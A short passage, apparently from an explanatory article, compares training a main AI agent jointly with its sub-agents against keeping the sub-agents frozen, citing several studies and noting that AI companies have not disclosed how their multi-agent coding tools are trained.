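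Moonshot's main results don't include a jointly trained team, and neither Feng, Zheng and colleagues nor Zhang, Li and colleagues include a team with frozen sub-agents in theirs. Other companies' products don't settle the question either. Zhang notes that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run several agents at once, but that neither company has disclosed whether it uses reinforcement learning to train them to coordinate.

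In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a main agent and its sub-agents together on research tasks, and reported better results and more stable training than with frozen sub-agents. This result is evidence against freezing sub-agents by default, but it doesn't show whether joint training would still be better with a hundred sub-agents, or after someone replaced them.
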